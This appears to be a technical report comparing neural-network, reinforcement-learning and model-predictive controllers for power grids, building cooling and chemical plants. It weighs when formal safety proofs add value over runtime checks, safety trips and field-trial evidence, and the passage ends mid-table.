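Another option is to give the solver the network's answer as a starting point and let it finish the calculation, which adds nothing to the cost of the plan. On the Texas grid, Bhan and colleagues found that this cut the solver's steps by a factor of 7.6, while Kemabonta and colleagues measured a speedup of only 1.12 times, which could have been chance. The two studies used different training methods, test cases and baselines. Starting from an ordinary DC solution already cut the steps by a factor of four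 in the first study, and did slightly better than the trained network in the second.

Pascal Van Hentenryck and colleagues at Georgia Tech have developed a third approach, in which a second network provides a *dual bound*, a proved lower limit on the cost. Suppose the network outputs a price of £49 per MWh for the city. If the city could buy or sell any amount at that price, it would pay £4,900 for its 100 MWh and make a profit of £29 on each of the 80 MWh it could get from the hydro plant, for a net cost of £2,580. Every real plan is also available in this imaginary market, so no real plan can cost less than £2,580. The bound is valid whatever price the network outputs, though a poor price makes it weaker.

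The repaired plan of 76 and 24 MW costs £2,720, which is 5.4% above the bound. An operator who accepts plans up to 2% above the bound would send this case to the solver. A plan of 79 and 21 MW costs £2,630, which is 1.9% above the bound, so the operator could use it at once. This plan is 1.2% above the £2,600 optimum, but the operator doesn't need to know the optimum to accept it.

Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, tested this on DC grids of up to 9,241 buses, with 240,000 cases each. On the largest grid, the solver took 711 seconds per batch on 24 processors. The combined system was over 1,100 times faster with a 2% tolerance and 60 to 80 times faster with a 0.5% tolerance. Training took 70 minutes, so an operator would have to run about six batches before saving any time overall.

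| Method | Largest grid tested | Speed | Cost above the solver's | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC solver (Kemabonta and colleagues) | 2,000 buses | 3.4 to 6.3 seconds per case | Reference | No overloads in solved cases |
| AC network with proved bounds (Giraud and colleagues) | 793 buses | About 60,000 times faster than a solver | Within about 1% on average | Voltage up to 0.35 beyond its limit |
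| AC network with repair (Bhan and colleagues) | 10,000 buses | About 6 times fewer solver steps | 0.57% | None after repair |
| DC network with dual bound (Klamkin and colleagues) | 9,241 buses | Over 1,100 times faster in large batches | At most 2%, proved | Generators within limits, but line overloads possible at a high price |

The speeds come from different machines and baselines, so only their rough size is meaningful. The method in the last row also solves the easier problem. Klamkin and colleagues' model allows line overloads but penalizes them heavily, so the certificate limits overloads only through their effect on cost. The method extends to other convex problems, but the full AC problem is not convex, so its dual bound has to come from a simplified version, and someone must still check the voltages and flows.

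### When the proof earns anything

An operator can test each answer before using it. One power-flow calculation shows whether the settings overload a line or push a voltage out of range in the actual case, rather than in the worst case imaginable. By Giraud and colleagues' figures for the 793-bus grid, the neural network that includes a power-flow calculation is still 140 times faster than the solver. If one answer in a hundred fails the check and goes to the solver, the whole process is still almost 60 times faster. If 18% fail, the lowest share of overloads that Kemabonta and colleagues found, it is about five times faster.

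The best permitted alternative to a verified network is therefore an unverified one whose outputs are checked, with a solver to take over if the check fails. Compared with this, the guarantee adds value only if it lets the operator skip the check, and today's bounds are too loose for that. The check takes a fraction of a second. In the city, an operator who skipped it and relied on the 4 MW bound alone would have to set hydro output 4 MW lower at all times, which would cost £120 an hour and add 4.6% to the bill at peak demand.

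Speed alone also adds little in ordinary dispatch, because American real-time markets typically set new prices every five minutes, which leaves time for a solver that takes a few seconds. If a network with repair produced plans that cost 0.57% more than the optimum across the $400bn American market, the extra cost could reach $2.3bn a year.

The best reply is that some uses need far more answers, or need them far sooner. To test the loss of each of 10,000 lines every five minutes, an operator would need almost three million power-flow calculations a day. Planners simulate thousands of possible days. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) lists real-time risk assessment among the main applications. For studies like these, a dual bound already certifies the cost of each answer, and a few bad answers among 240,000 may not change the conclusion.

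Screening for dangerous failures is more promising, because one missed case can matter. If engineers could prove that a network's predicted flows are never wrong by more than 10 MW, they could skip the full calculation for every line predicted to be more than 10 MW below its limit. This would save computing time without any loss of safety, but a bound of several hundred MW would clear very few lines. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) works towards certified conditions for this kind of network.

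Urgency is a weaker reason than it seems for relying on a proof instead of checking each answer. If a power-flow check takes about 1/140 of the time that a solver does, it would take less than a twentieth of a second on the Texas grid. That is fast enough for a controller with a second to act, though not for one with only milliseconds. But optimal power flow describes a grid in steady state, and a grid is not in steady state in the first moments after a fault, so a proof about steady flows would not cover the period when there is no time for a check.

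Venzke and colleagues in 2020 and Klamkin and colleagues in 2025 both say the lack of guarantees is a major obstacle to adoption. Both groups develop such guarantees, and neither cites an operator that rejected a network because it lacked them. Their experiments, like the others described here, use public test grids or synthetic ones, so they cannot show what would persuade grid operators. Klamkin and colleagues also argue that worst-case verification is a poor basis for deciding whether to adopt a network, because it takes a lot of computation and is too pessimistic. They prefer to certify each answer as the network produces it and run the solver when the certificate is not good enough.

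## Cooling data centres and office buildings

Researchers have mostly tested neural networks for power flow on public or synthetic grids, but in buildings they have let learned controllers run real equipment, sometimes for months. These controllers had no formal proofs, so the trials roughly measure what unverified learning adds to conventional control.

The world spends on the order of $1 trillion a year on energy for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), according to an estimate by Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*. Cooling accounts for about 38% of data centres' energy use, according to Heat Pumping Technologies' *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems*.

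### Chillers, fans and hand-set rules

Fans in a large building blow warm indoor air over coils filled with cold water, which absorbs the heat. Pumps carry the warmed water to a chiller, a large refrigerator that cools it and moves the heat into a second loop of water. A cooling tower outside then releases that heat by evaporation. The operator chooses setpoints, such as the temperature of the chilled water, and simple local controllers adjust the valves and motors to reach them.

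Saving energy in one part of the system can increase energy use in another. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of the air flow, so halving the flow cuts fan power by about seven-eighths. But at half the flow, the air must be twice as far below room temperature to remove the same heat, which may make the chiller use more energy. On a cool day, outside air can provide that lower temperature with almost no additional energy.

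Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that setpoints in most chiller plants follow rules that engineers write in advance. A rule might start a second chiller whenever the first is close to full load. It is hard to write rules that come close to the best combination of settings for every load and weather condition, and equipment also changes with age.

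### Building an MPC for an office

Model predictive control (MPC) needs a model that predicts indoor temperature. A common one treats the building like an electrical circuit, with heat in place of current:

C × dT/dt = (Tₘ − T)/Rₘ + (Tₒ − T)/Rₒ + Q

T is the indoor temperature, Tₘ the temperature of the building's heavy materials and Tₒ the temperature outside. The two Rs measure resistance to heat flow, C is the heat needed to warm the indoor space by one degree, and Q is the heat from equipment, people and the sun, minus any cooling. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) fitted this model to a house in Indiana. With their numbers, if the heating stops when it is 20 °C inside and −10 °C outside, the indoor temperature starts to fall at about 2.2 °C an hour. An optimizer can use such predictions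 to decide when to heat or cool.

Blum, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Field demonstration and implementation analysis of model predictive control*, built a model predictive controller for two office floors in Berkeley, California. Their software re-estimated the model's parameters every day from recent measurements. It downloaded weather forecasts and predicted the heat from office equipment using the equipment's average power use at the same hour and weekday over the previous 90 days. Every ten minutes it planned the next 24 hours of fan speeds, cooling, reheating and outside air, minimising power use plus a penalty for zone temperatures outside 22.2 to 23.2 °C.

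The temperature range was a soft limit, so the optimizer could always find a plan, even on days when no plan would keep every zone comfortable. The minimum air flow that stopped the cooling coils from freezing was a hard limit.

The team alternated between MPC and the existing controls roughly every other week in late 2020, giving 31 days with MPC and 27 without. They estimated that MPC cut HVAC energy use by 40%. On a mild day, the existing controls ran the fans at about 80% of full flow, while MPC supplied cooler air at about half of full flow. By the cube rule, the lower flow cuts fan power by roughly three-quarters.

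But the old controls were easy to beat. They kept most settings constant and generally left the rooftop units on, partly to protect rooms full of computer equipment. A better schedule written by hand might have achieved some of the 40%.

### Learned controllers at Google and beyond

In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, introduced a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. It cut cooling energy by about 40%, but staff had to carry out the recommendations, which Packt Hub reports took too much effort and supervision. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (August 2018) that an AI system now controlled the cooling directly, with operators supervising it.

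Every five minutes, the system fed readings from thousands of sensors into neural networks, which predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* reports an improvement of 12% at first and about 30% after nine months. Neither the 2016 nor the 2018 figure compares the system with a tuned MPC, so neither shows how much of the gain required neural networks.

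It is unclear whether the 2018 system should count as reinforcement learning (RL). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes it unless a public primary source shows that it used RL rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked at DeepMind and Google, describe their RL algorithm as similar to the one used in Google's data centres. A program that predicts the result of each possible action and picks the best one is close to model predictive control (MPC) with a learned model, so the baseline used for comparison matters more than whether the system is called RL.

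Another Google team used MPC explicitly. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues let a controller with little prior knowledge explore a server floor for a few hours, then fitted a linear model to the data and used it to control temperature and air flow. The controller ran the floor safely and more efficiently than the existing PID controllers, which adjust a valve or fan according to the size, duration and rate of change of the temperature error. Although a NIPS review of the paper (2018) describes such existing controllers as simple, conservative and tuned by hand, the result suggests that MPC would have been a serious rival to Google's neural networks, since it needed only a linear model and a few hours of data.

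Luo and colleagues tested RL outside data centres, which have fairly stable demand for cooling. They used a university's chiller plant and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller took in 50 measurements and evaluated 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings. A group of neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The team first trained the networks on records of the old controller, then retrained them daily.

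Compared with rules from Trane, the building-management company that took part, RL used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. Khabbazi and colleagues list the trial as lasting 90 days. Because the baseline was a set of rules, these savings also don't show what RL adds to MPC.

The two controllers alternated daily, which kept the weather similar for both but may have distorted the result. If RL let the building warm up by evening, Trane's rules had to remove the extra heat the next day, which would bias the comparison in RL's favour. Blum and colleagues switched roughly weekly to reduce this effect.

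### How trials exaggerate savings

Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers that describe 206 field tests of MPC and RL. They think that 71% of the papers used methods that may give unreliable savings, for three main reasons:

- **Simulated baselines.** Some teams compared a real building under the new controller with a computer model of it under the old one. The model's errors can be as large as the saving.
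- **Controlling only a few rooms.** If one office is allowed to warm up, it draws cooling from its neighbours, whose equipment then has to work harder. Commercial tests of this kind reported average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% for whole buildings. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) makes the same criticism.
- **Short tests.** A new controller can take over a cool building, let it warm up and leave the old controller to cool it again. Commercial tests of less than a week averaged savings of 41%, compared with 15% for longer ones. Almost half of the commercial tests with a known length lasted less than a week.

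After removing tests with these flaws, Khabbazi and colleagues found that commercial buildings saved an average of 15% of energy and 13% of cost, with longer tests given more weight. In homes, the averages were 22% and 16%. The commercial cost figure comes from only six tests. Only 9% of papers gave confidence intervals to show how uncertain their results were.

Among the review's commercial trials that lasted at least a week and used a measured baseline, the median energy saving is about 24% for the 20 papers on MPC and 14% for the five on RL. Where a paper gives a range, these figures use the midpoint. The comparison is rough and doesn't show that MPC is better, because the buildings and baselines differ and some of the tests covered only a few rooms.

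| Trial | Controller | Compared with | Test length | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 (MacSurfer) | Neural networks | Earlier operation | 9 months | 12%, rising to about 30% |
| University chiller plant (Luo and colleagues) | RL | Hand-set rules | About 90 days | 9% |
| Shops, flats and clinic (Luo and colleagues) | RL | Hand-set rules | About 90 days | 13% |
| Building in Nashville (Khabbazi and colleagues) | RL | Measured baseline | 365 days | 13% to 14% |
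| Berkeley offices (Blum and colleagues) | MPC | Nearly constant settings | 31 days | 40% |
| Office, courthouse, hospital and school (Khabbazi and colleagues) | Commercial MPC product | Measured baseline | 108 to 170 days | −0.4% to 8.9% |

The commercial product in the last row, a useful check on the research results, saved much less than the Berkeley MPC and in one case slightly increased energy use. Blum and colleagues note that poorly tuned equipment and special requirements, such as strict air pressure in hospitals, can prevent MPC from achieving its full potential savings.

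Electricity prices can affect savings as much as the control algorithm does. *Commercial building HVAC demand flexibility with model predictive control* describes tests in a large Berkeley office under four time-varying price patterns. Model predictive control cut yearly costs by up to 61% compared with the existing rules. Khabbazi and colleagues expect larger savings under complicated prices, because good rules for them are harder to write, but they had too few reliable tests to check this.

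### MPC and RL in the same building

The fairest way to compare the two controllers is to run both in the same building. Mulayim and colleagues did this in the Indiana house, running each for about a month. Compared with constant settings, MPC saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy and RL saved 20.9%. The 95% confidence intervals were very wide (4% to 31% for MPC and 3% to 38% for RL), and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

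RL also kept the house colder, at an average of 18.3 °C, compared with 19.1 °C under MPC and 19.9 °C under the old control. The occupants complained of discomfort three times under RL. After adjusting for indoor temperature, the savings were 8.0% for RL and 11.3% for MPC, though this difference was not significant either. More than half of RL's apparent saving therefore seems to have come from keeping the house colder rather than from better control.

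The experiment had other weaknesses. The MPC data came from early 2023 and the RL data from early 2025, so the weather differed and the comparison relied on statistical adjustment. The RL controller contained an MPC and used learning to keep adjusting that MPC's model and priorities, so its results may not apply to RL that trains a neural network to choose actions directly.

Mulayim and colleagues also describe a comparison in a commercial test building, where a form of MPC saved over 50% and RL saved 48%. Controller failures there often came from communication errors rather than from the algorithms. Simulated comparisons have given conflicting results.

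In the small-town example, which uses made-up costs, an unverified neural network cost 3 less than MPC. Field trials in buildings don't show a clear difference between the two. Most of the saving comes from replacing fixed rules with a controller that predicts and optimizes, so MPC is the right baseline for a verified controller here too.

### The engineering bill

If MPC saves as much energy as RL, the case for RL depends largely on how much work each takes to install. Blum and colleagues estimate that installing their MPC took 239 person-days.

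| Task | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Preparation, including data collection and new sensors | 70 |
| Models and forecasts | 79 |
| Controller software | 30 |
| Deployment, testing and maintenance | 60 |

Most of the team had not installed MPC in a working building before, so later installations should take less time. But the total leaves out the work of developing the free software toolkit they used.

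Mulayim and colleagues put the cost of an engineer-day in the United States at over $1,000. At that rate, the Berkeley MPC would cost at least $239,000. To recover this in five years from a 13% cost saving, the owner would need an HVAC energy bill of about $370,000 a year, which is very large for two floors of offices. Hardware can be much cheaper. Khabbazi and colleagues cite an MPC in a small commercial building that needed only $975 of hardware.

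Learning may reduce the engineering labour, but there is little evidence on how much. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up a new house would take nine engineer-days for their MPC and six for their RL controller, including four for sensors and connections in either case. Even one engineer-day could cost more than a typical home would save on energy in several years. RL can still require modelling, because most teams first train the controller in a simulator that somebody has to build.

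AI coding agents should now be able to do much of the modelling and programming, which took 109 of the 239 days in Berkeley. They would help less with installing sensors, getting access to building systems and agreeing the changes with facilities staff. The cost of MPC is therefore likely to fall, which would weaken one of the main arguments for replacing it with RL.

Khabbazi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither MPC nor RL had spread widely in the industry, and only 13 of the 104 papers they reviewed discussed costs or related difficulties. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, published in March 2026, treats the work of Luo and colleagues as two field experiments rather than a broad rollout. Google had its system running in several data centres by 2018, but it owns large sites with big cooling bills and can spread the engineering cost across them.

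### Protection without a proof

These trials relied on several ordinary safeguards, the simplest of which was a limit on what the controller could request. In the Indiana house, a fixed rule blocked thermostat settings below 17 °C, whatever MPC or RL proposed. Luo and colleagues' controller considered only settings within fixed ranges, and the building's own software then checked each request and could change it.

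Luo and colleagues also rejected actions whose effects were too uncertain. They trained several neural networks and used the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. An action passed only if

average prediction + α × spread ≤ limit

where α sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose chilled water must stay at or below 8 °C and α is 2. An action with a predicted temperature of 7.4 °C and a spread of 0.2 °C passes, because the total is 7.8 °C. An action with a prediction of 7.2 °C and a spread of 0.5 °C fails at 8.2 °C, even though its average prediction is cooler. This filter is sensible, but all the networks can make the same mistake if none has seen a similar situation. Luo and colleagues say that it keeps the system within limits only if the predictions are correct.

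The old controller also serves as a backup. In Berkeley, the building's software checked the range of each MPC setting and how fast it changed. An operator could switch MPC off, and a watchdog program returned control to the old rules if MPC stopped sending signals for too long. When the server that held the MPC's database failed, the old rules took over after about ten minutes, and the team restarted MPC the next day.

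Google's 2018 system had eight safety mechanisms, according to ITOps Times, and was supervised by operators. With these safeguards, Google already let AI act without a person carrying out each step, which is one of the benefits that advocates expect from proofs. Google owned the data centres, so it could decide for itself what evidence was enough.

### What a proof would add

The value of a proof depends partly on how quickly a failure can cause harm. An office usually warms slowly enough for a watchdog or a person to step in, but a data centre leaves less time. If all cooling stopped, 1 MW of servers would warm 5,000 m³ of air by about 10 °C a minute, assuming the air absorbed all the heat. Metal and walls would slow the warming, and servers can shut themselves off before they are damaged, but a ten-minute watchdog would be too slow.

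Suppose a data centre uses 10 MW on average, of which 38% goes on cooling, and pays £100 per megawatt-hour. Cooling costs £3.3m a year, so a controller that saves 15% is worth about £500,000 a year. If overheating would cost £5m and verifying the controller cuts the yearly chance of it from 0.5% to 0.1%, verification saves £20,000 a year on average. But if the verified controller uses 1% more cooling energy than the unverified one, it adds about £28,000 a year to the remaining £2.8m bill, which is more than verification saves. Verification would be worth much more to a data centre whose customers could lose £100m in an outage.

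A proof could also justify a smaller safety margin. Operators who fear hot spots may keep a server hall cooler than the equipment needs, and a guaranteed maximum temperature might let them raise the setting. But the guarantee would depend on accurate measurements. Some outdoor sensors in Berkeley were wrong by 4 to 5 °C, and replacing the air filters changed the relationship between fan speed and power. An operator might gain more from better sensors, which would also improve MPC.

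Teams reported failures including lost connections, a failed server, missing data and a compressor that kept shutting down. A proof about the controller alone would have been hard to extend to these failures. With the RL controller in Indiana, a lost command could also enter the training data as if the thermostat had carried it out. That controller learned a model in which sunlight cooled the house. It still saved energy, but a proof based on that model would have relied on a false description of the building.

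Frequent retraining also complicates verification. Luo and colleagues updated their neural networks every day, so a proof about one day's network would not cover the next day's. A proof about a fixed filter or fallback would avoid this problem if it held for any action the network might propose. An office operator would have little financial reason to pay for even that proof, because a failure there usually means a few uncomfortable hours.

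## Reinforcement learning in chemical plants

In January 2022, JSR, a Japanese chemical company, and Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, let a controller trained by reinforcement learning (RL) run part of a working chemical plant for 35 days. The plant later adopted it for regular use. The companies describe many tests but no formal proof. A bad control decision in a chemical plant can start a fire or release poisonous gas, so operators have far more reason to want a proof than an office manager does. This case suggests that some hazardous industries will accept a learned controller without a formal proof.

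### What refineries had already accepted

Model predictive control (MPC) developed in this industry. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports that engineers at Shell Oil first used their version in 1973. By the end of 1999, suppliers reported more than 4,600 applications, over twice as many as five years earlier, and 67% of those they classified were in refining. These counts are rough because suppliers decided for themselves what counted as one application and left out systems that companies such as ExxonMobil had installed on their own.

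Most of the money comes from running closer to a limit. Suppose a product must be at least 99% pure and its purity varies by 0.6 percentage points either way. The operator has to aim for 99.6%, and the extra purity takes steam. If MPC cuts the variation to 0.2 points, the operator can aim for 99.2% and use less steam. Early users reported gains of $150,000 a year on one refinery column and $220,000 on two columns in a PVC plant. Better control gave these plants the kind of smaller safety margin that advocates of verified AI expect from proofs.

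The controllers had few guarantees. Theorists had worked out how to build an MPC that is always stable if its model is perfect, but Qin and Badgwell found that no commercial product made full use of the idea. Engineers simulated each controller before switching it on, but they could not simulate every combination of limits that might apply at once, since even twenty limits allow over a million combinations. Most products treated limits on the plant's outputs as soft, because a hard limit can make the controller unstable or leave it with no valid plan after a large disturbance. Refineries installed thousands of these controllers anyway, though suppliers may have adopted more of the theory since then.

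*Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a later survey, from 2018, that supports the same conclusion. Of the 77 members of an international committee of control specialists, 66 answered. Among them, 62% said MPC already had a high impact, and 85% expected it to have one in future. Only 26% said robust control already had a high impact. Robust control designs controllers with guarantees that hold despite a stated amount of error in the model. Among members with a background in the process industries, 9% said robust control had a high impact, and 59% said MPC did.

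Many of these members work in universities or research groups rather than control rooms. They answered questions about impact, not about how often plants rely on a theoretical guarantee, so the survey is only indirect evidence that plants can do without one.

### A column that MPC could not run

JSR's controller ran a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates two substances by boiling the mixture. The two had similar boiling points, which made them harder to separate. The column runs on waste heat from other parts of the plant, and steam makes up any shortfall. The controller had to keep the right amount of liquid in the column and the product pure enough while using as little steam as possible.

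Simple PID control handled the liquid level, but operators adjusted two waste-heat valves by hand. *From Automation to Autonomy*, a set of Yokogawa slides (Chai, 2026), reports that the plant had tried and failed to automate this work with MPC and rule-based methods. Yokogawa (2022) blames sudden weather changes, such as rain or snow, and the limits of existing methods. PID copes badly with several disturbances at once, and conventional model-based control struggles when liquids vaporize quickly or the raw material changes a lot.

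Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed the RL algorithm in 2018. They tried it on a set of three linked water tanks and then on a simulated chemical plant. For JSR's column, the companies spent 18 months on the project and gave the controller real valves only after several stages of testing:

1. They built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller in it. Chai says that this took just 30 to 40 learning cycles.
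2. They ran the controller on past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred.
3. They fed it live data, checked stability and product quality, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.
4. They connected it to the plant's existing control system, kept the interlocks and other safety functions in place, and planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

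The controller then ran continuously for 840 hours. Staff monitored it but essentially did not have to intervene, and the product was good enough to ship.

After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and ran for most of a year. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over this part of JSR's business, formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Chai reports that the controller had completed three years of full operation by July 2026.

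### What the 40% measures

Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller cut steam use and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of all the steam the column used, the column's total would have fallen by 10%. The companies do not give the savings in tonnes of steam or in money, so outsiders cannot calculate the controller's financial benefit.

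Manual control is a fair baseline if MPC really had failed on these valves, because an operator was then the best conventional option available. In that case, RL did something that conventional control could not, which none of the field trials in buildings clearly showed. But the evidence comes from the supplier, Yokogawa, which doesn't describe how hard anyone had tried to make MPC work. A better nonlinear model might have solved the problem.

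Since the plant could use an unverified controller, none of the 40% counts towards the guarantee's share.

Yokogawa says that the same control model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Chai's slides also list no model changes or tuning, but add that the AI "learned new process dynamics" after the modification. Even if the controller stayed the same, a proof would have needed a new world model because the plant had changed.

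### Larger plants and a standard product

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated AI agents were running at Fadhili, a large Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents control the unit that removes acid gas, a more serious job than setting two valves. Such units wash raw gas with a chemical called an amine, then heat the amine with steam to reuse it. The gas they remove commonly includes hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous.

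Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use. The plant was still evaluating the system in detail at the time. A drop from earlier use would not show how much a well-tuned MPC could have saved. Yokogawa again trained the agents in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that the plant's safety and interlock functions remained intact.

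Yokogawa now sells AI functions as a standard part of CENTUM, its main control system. The new version went on sale on 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the RL controller runs in the same field devices as ordinary control loops, but AI agents wrote that article and no person reviewed it before publication.

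Some companies use learned models only to recommend settings, and operators make the final decision. Evonik does this at sites in Germany and Belgium, where models trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios recommend settings for separating 1-butene from similar molecules. The company reported in November 2026 that steam use per unit of product had fallen by around 6% in the first applications. Plants like these often run with a margin to protect product quality, and the models help operators determine how much margin they need. A proof might justify removing the operator from the decision, although ENEOS Materials has already done so without one.

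### A separate device that can stop the plant

Chemical plants can tolerate an imperfect controller because they rely on several other layers of protection to prevent accidents. An alarm alerts an operator when the pressure is too high. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, so nobody can, for example, start heating a column before its cooling water is flowing. If the pressure keeps rising, a safety instrumented system shuts off the steam. Engineers call this shutdown a trip.

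The international standard IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems in the process industries. A typical system has its own pressure sensors, small logic unit and valve. Its rule can be as simple as "if two of the three sensors read above 8 bar, close the steam valve". Engineers can test that rule completely, and it works the same way whether a person, an MPC or an RL controller caused the pressure to rise.

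The calculation behind such a design is a short multiplication. Suppose the ordinary controller lets the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the trip fails one time in 200. If the failures are independent, an accident happens at a rate of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 a year

or once in 20,000 years. The table shows what happens if an RL controller is ten times worse. The figures are made up, but they are in the range that engineers use.

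| | Ordinary controller | RL, same trip | RL, better trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pressure rises per year | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the operator misses the alarm | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that the trip fails | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Average time between accidents | 20,000 years | 2,000 years | 20,000 years |

A more reliable trip fully makes up for the worse controller. The owner can buy such a trip without knowing how the RL controller works.

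### Why a proof about the optimizer may be redundant

If the trip keeps the plant safe whatever the optimizer does, a proof about the optimizer adds very little safety. The guarantee comes from the trip, a small separate device that engineers have known how to build for decades. The small town's rule about its battery reserve worked the same way.

Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they build that system to the standard too. If a researcher proved that a neural network would cause a dangerous pressure rise only once in 1,000 years, the engineers would still have to use the 11-year figure and buy the same safety trip. The rule is sensible because a proof about software doesn't prevent valves from sticking or sensors from drifting.

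Somebody also has to show that the RL controller causes dangerous rises no more often than the engineers assumed. To establish with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one in ten years, a plant would need about 30 years of operation without one. A 35-day trial is far too short to show this, but a simulation or a proof could. Alternatively, the owner can assume that the controller is bad and pay for the better trip, which I suspect is usually cheaper than verifying a neural network.

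### Where a trip is not enough

Trips cost money even when they work as intended. Samad and colleagues mention that a chemical reactor's output can be worth tens of millions of dollars a year. If the output is worth $36.5m a year, each lost day costs $100,000. If a trip stops production for two days, an RL controller that causes one extra trip a year has to save at least $200,000 elsewhere to break even. Restarting is also risky because it takes the plant through unusual conditions. An operator would therefore pay something for a proof that the controller stays well away from the trip point.

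Unlike major accidents, trips are common enough to count. After 35 days without a trip, an operator can be 95% confident only that the controller causes fewer than about 31 a year. After three years without one, that limit falls below one a year. The operator can therefore learn most of what it needs from experience, though it may lose a few days if the controller turns out to be poor. The proof would mainly provide the answer earlier.

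Another objection is that trips and interlocks cover only the hazards that somebody foresaw. An RL controller searches for unusual solutions, so it might save steam in a way that no operator would have tried, such as heating and cooling a vessel many times a day. Pressure and temperature could stay within their limits while the metal slowly cracked. This danger is real, but a proof covers only what its specification includes, so it wouldn't rule out the cracking either unless an engineer had foreseen it. Once the hazard is known, a simple limit on how fast and how often the controller can move the valve may be enough to prevent it.

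The objection I find most convincing is that some systems can't be shut down safely. Shutting down a column in a chemical plant for a week does mostly financial harm, but shutting down an electricity grid is itself an accident. The Iberian blackout showed that protection that monitors only one machine can save that machine while helping to bring down the grid. Grid operators can partly address this by cutting off some customers to save the rest, but choosing whom to cut off and when is a difficult control problem.

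The premise about hazardous industries looks much better for aircraft, which can't stop in flight either. Samad and colleagues write that commercial aircraft still use versions of PID for flight control, at least partly because certifying anything new takes so long, while MPC runs in refineries and paper mills. They add that a plant can keep an engineer on site to adjust its one custom-built controller. A car maker or medical implant manufacturer may put the same controller into hundreds of thousands of products, and correcting a mistake means a recall. A single proof that covers all of those copies could be worth far more than a proof about one column in Japan.

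Even in a system that has to keep running, the proof could cover a backup controller instead of the optimizer. This controller, like the one in Dalrymple's design, would do the job that the trip (the automatic shutdown) does in a chemical plant.

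## Learned controllers with safety proofs beside robust model predictive control

A verified controller, whether main or backup, does not have to be a neural network. Model predictive control (MPC) can come with a proof that it will always have a safe plan, even when forecasts are wrong by up to a stated amount. In the small-town example, the verified MPC cost 91 a year and the verified network cost 90. A regulator that required a proof could permit both, so the learned controller has to offer something that verified MPC lacks.

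### Why one safe plan leads to the next

With a three-step horizon, MPC solves this problem at every step:

minimise c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + c(x₂, u₂) + F(x₃)

subject to

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

every xₖ and uₖ within its limits

x₃ in the terminal set

Here x is the state of the system, such as the charge in a battery, and u is the controller's action. The model f predicts the next state, c is the cost of each step, and F estimates the costs beyond the horizon. Once the system's state is in the terminal set, a simple, known rule can keep it there forever without breaking a limit.

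For the town, a suitable terminal set is "at least 1 MWh in the battery, unless a peak has just passed". The simple rule comes from the town's safety proof and keeps that reserve for hours when demand exceeds the generator's 5 MW.

If MPC has a valid plan u₀, u₁, u₂ that ends in the terminal set, it carries out u₀. An hour later, u₁ and u₂ are still valid because the model's prediction was correct. The simple rule supplies a third action that keeps the system in the terminal set, which completes a new valid plan. The same argument applies every hour, so MPC always has a valid plan, a property engineers call recursive feasibility.

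The solver will often find a plan with a lower objective value than this one, but safety doesn't depend on finding one. If the solver runs out of time, the controller can continue with the old plan.

### What protection against forecast errors costs

The argument above assumes the forecast is right. Robust MPC drops this assumption by tightening the limits on the plan, so that the real system stays within the true limits for any forecast error up to a stated size.

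In the original example, the town's 3 MWh battery starts empty, and the forecast hourly demand is 2, 3 and 1 MWh. The cheapest plan, at £1,200, switches the generator off in the third hour and empties the battery, so the town runs short if total demand is even slightly higher than forecast.

Each hourly forecast can now be wrong by up to 0.5 MWh in either direction. The generator can correct the first hour's error in the second hour. It is off in the third hour, so the errors of the last two hours can total 1 MWh.

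| End of hour | Largest uncorrected error (MWh) | Tightened limits on the planned charge (MWh) | Planned charge (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
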